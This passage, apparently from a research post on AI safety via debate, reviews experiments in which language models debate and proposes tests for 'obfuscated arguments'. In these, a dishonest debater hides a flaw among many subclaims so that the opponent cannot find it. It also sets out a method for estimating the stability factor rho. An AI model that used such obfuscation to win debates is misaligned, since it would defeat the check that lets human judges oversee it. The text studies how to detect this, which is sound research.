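For comparison, they ran debates between untrained models on 300 held-out questions, but the figures for the trained models come from the training debates. They also described a recursive debate as a baseline but reported no results for it, so the experiment doesn't show whether using Bob's probabilities is better than letting him pick a subclaim.

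None of these quantities measures stability. Guan and Hou present the repeated checks at the leaves as a way to reflect the stability requirement, but repetition only makes the leaf verdicts less noisy. It doesn't change how much a wrong answer to a subclaim affects the claim above. When they list which of the theory's assumptions failed, they replace stability with whether the subclaims stay relevant to the claim. They also don't describe an aggregator, and rho is undefined without one.

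The experiment didn't test for obfuscation either. Guan and Hou kept the trees shallow to save computation, and they planted no hidden flaws. Even with shallow trees, 120 rounds of training took four days and 200 gigabytes of graphics memory for the largest model, which had 8 billion parameters.

FBS debate seems to have no implementation with language models yet. The October 2026 paper by Li and colleagues contains only theory.

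| Experiment | Recursive splitting | Room for long honest arguments | Training to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasky and colleagues | No | Limited: two rounds of speeches | No |
| Jiang and colleagues | Partly, through the search for a disputed step | Limited: a short discussion | No |
| Carro and colleagues | No | No: 300 words per debater | No |
| Kenton and colleagues | No | Not for Bob: at most 150 words | Yes |
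| Guan and Hou | Yes | No: shallow trees | Attempted, but Alice barely changed |

### Designing an experiment that could find obfuscation

Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend giving the debaters different roles. Alice should propose a solution and defend it with evidence, while Bob should look for flaws and judge how plausible the evidence is. They also recommend using explicit probabilities. For example, researchers could ask both models whether each step of Alice's argument seems true and compare the probabilities they assign to "yes". Finally, they recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice.

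Kenton and colleagues followed only the first of these. Their debaters gave no probabilities, and each batch of training data was split about evenly between the two roles. FBS debate would be simpler to try, because an ordinary program can play Bob and only Alice has to learn.

In the discussion under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Irving said that the experiments since 2018 had been too underpowered to detect obfuscation, and called for datasets designed to reveal it. Pfau's "proof advice" questions could form such a dataset, because the textbook gives the right answer. Pfau chose them to stand in for research advice, such as which experiment to run next, where people have no answer key.

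Barnes wanted well-informed, well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate. She also wanted researchers to ask whether debate gives the correct answer "with very high reliability", rather than whether it beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin. Detecting a small margin takes so many examples that each has to be brief and shallow. For instance, an experiment needs about 1,600 judgements in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 50% to 55%. But 29 correct judgements out of 29 would show with 95% confidence that judges are right more than 90% of the time, so researchers could spend hours on each debate. The 57.6% that Carro and colleagues found falls far short of very high reliability.

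A direct test for obfuscation would use false arguments whose flaws the researchers know. They could measure how often Bob recognises that an argument is false and how often he picks the false subclaim. If he recognised 95% of false arguments but picked the false subclaim in only 12% of ten-way splits, where guessing would give 10%, the flaws would count as obfuscated even though he could usually tell that the arguments were false. Flaws that researchers plant may be easier to find than those a trained opponent would choose, so the next step would be to train Alice against Bob and see whether the gap between the two rates widens.

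### Estimating rho by changing the answers

For an aggregator with an explicit formula, such as majority vote, the linear program gives rho directly. In an ordinary argument, the aggregator is often a person's sense of what the evidence adds up to. Researchers could work out how it behaves by changing the answers to subclaims:

1. Take a real claim, an honest split into subclaims, and the best available answers to them.
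2. Reverse the answers in one set of subclaims. Show judges the altered list and ask whether the claim would hold if every answer on it were correct.
3. Do the same for other sets. Those that change the verdict are the sensitive blocks.
4. Solve the linear program for these blocks.

Suppose the claim that a drug works has six subclaims: five trials each found a benefit, and the patient registry that all five used is reliable. Judges say the claim would survive the loss of any two trials but not three, and that it would fail if the registry were unreliable. The best dual weights are 1 for the registry and 1/3 for each trial, so rho is 1 + 5/3, or about 2.7. Six subclaims form only 63 nonempty sets, so judges could consider reversing each set.

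Reversing answers at random would understate how much errors can affect the verdict. If each of the six answers had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the verdict would change about 10.8% of the time, which suggests a factor of only 1.08. An opponent who coordinated the errors could change it 26.7% of the time with the same error rate for each answer. The search therefore has to look for the most damaging sets of reversals.

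Thirty subclaims can form about a billion sets, and judges can consider only a few. The sensitive blocks they find still give a lower limit on rho. For example, if reversing any one of eight answers overturns the claim, rho is at least 8. An upper limit is much harder to establish, because a single sensitive block that nobody tried could raise rho. This method therefore makes it easier to show that a large argument is fragile than to show that it is stable.

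The judges are another source of error. They may rely on what they already believe about the drug instead of accepting the altered answers. Using unfamiliar topics or disguised names would help prevent this. Judges may also disagree about which changes would overturn the claim. Researchers could calculate rho twice, first using the blocks that most judges consider sensitive, then using every block that at least a tenth of them consider sensitive. If the second figure is much higher, the argument's stability depends on who judges it.

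Researchers could check an estimate of rho by running one level of FBS debate. In the drug example, Bob would pick the registry 37.5% of the time and each trial 12.5% of the time. If Alice lies about the claim, he should pick a false subclaim in at least 37.5% of runs, whichever answers she falsifies. A clearly lower rate over many runs would mean the judges had missed a sensitive block and that the true rho is higher than the estimate.
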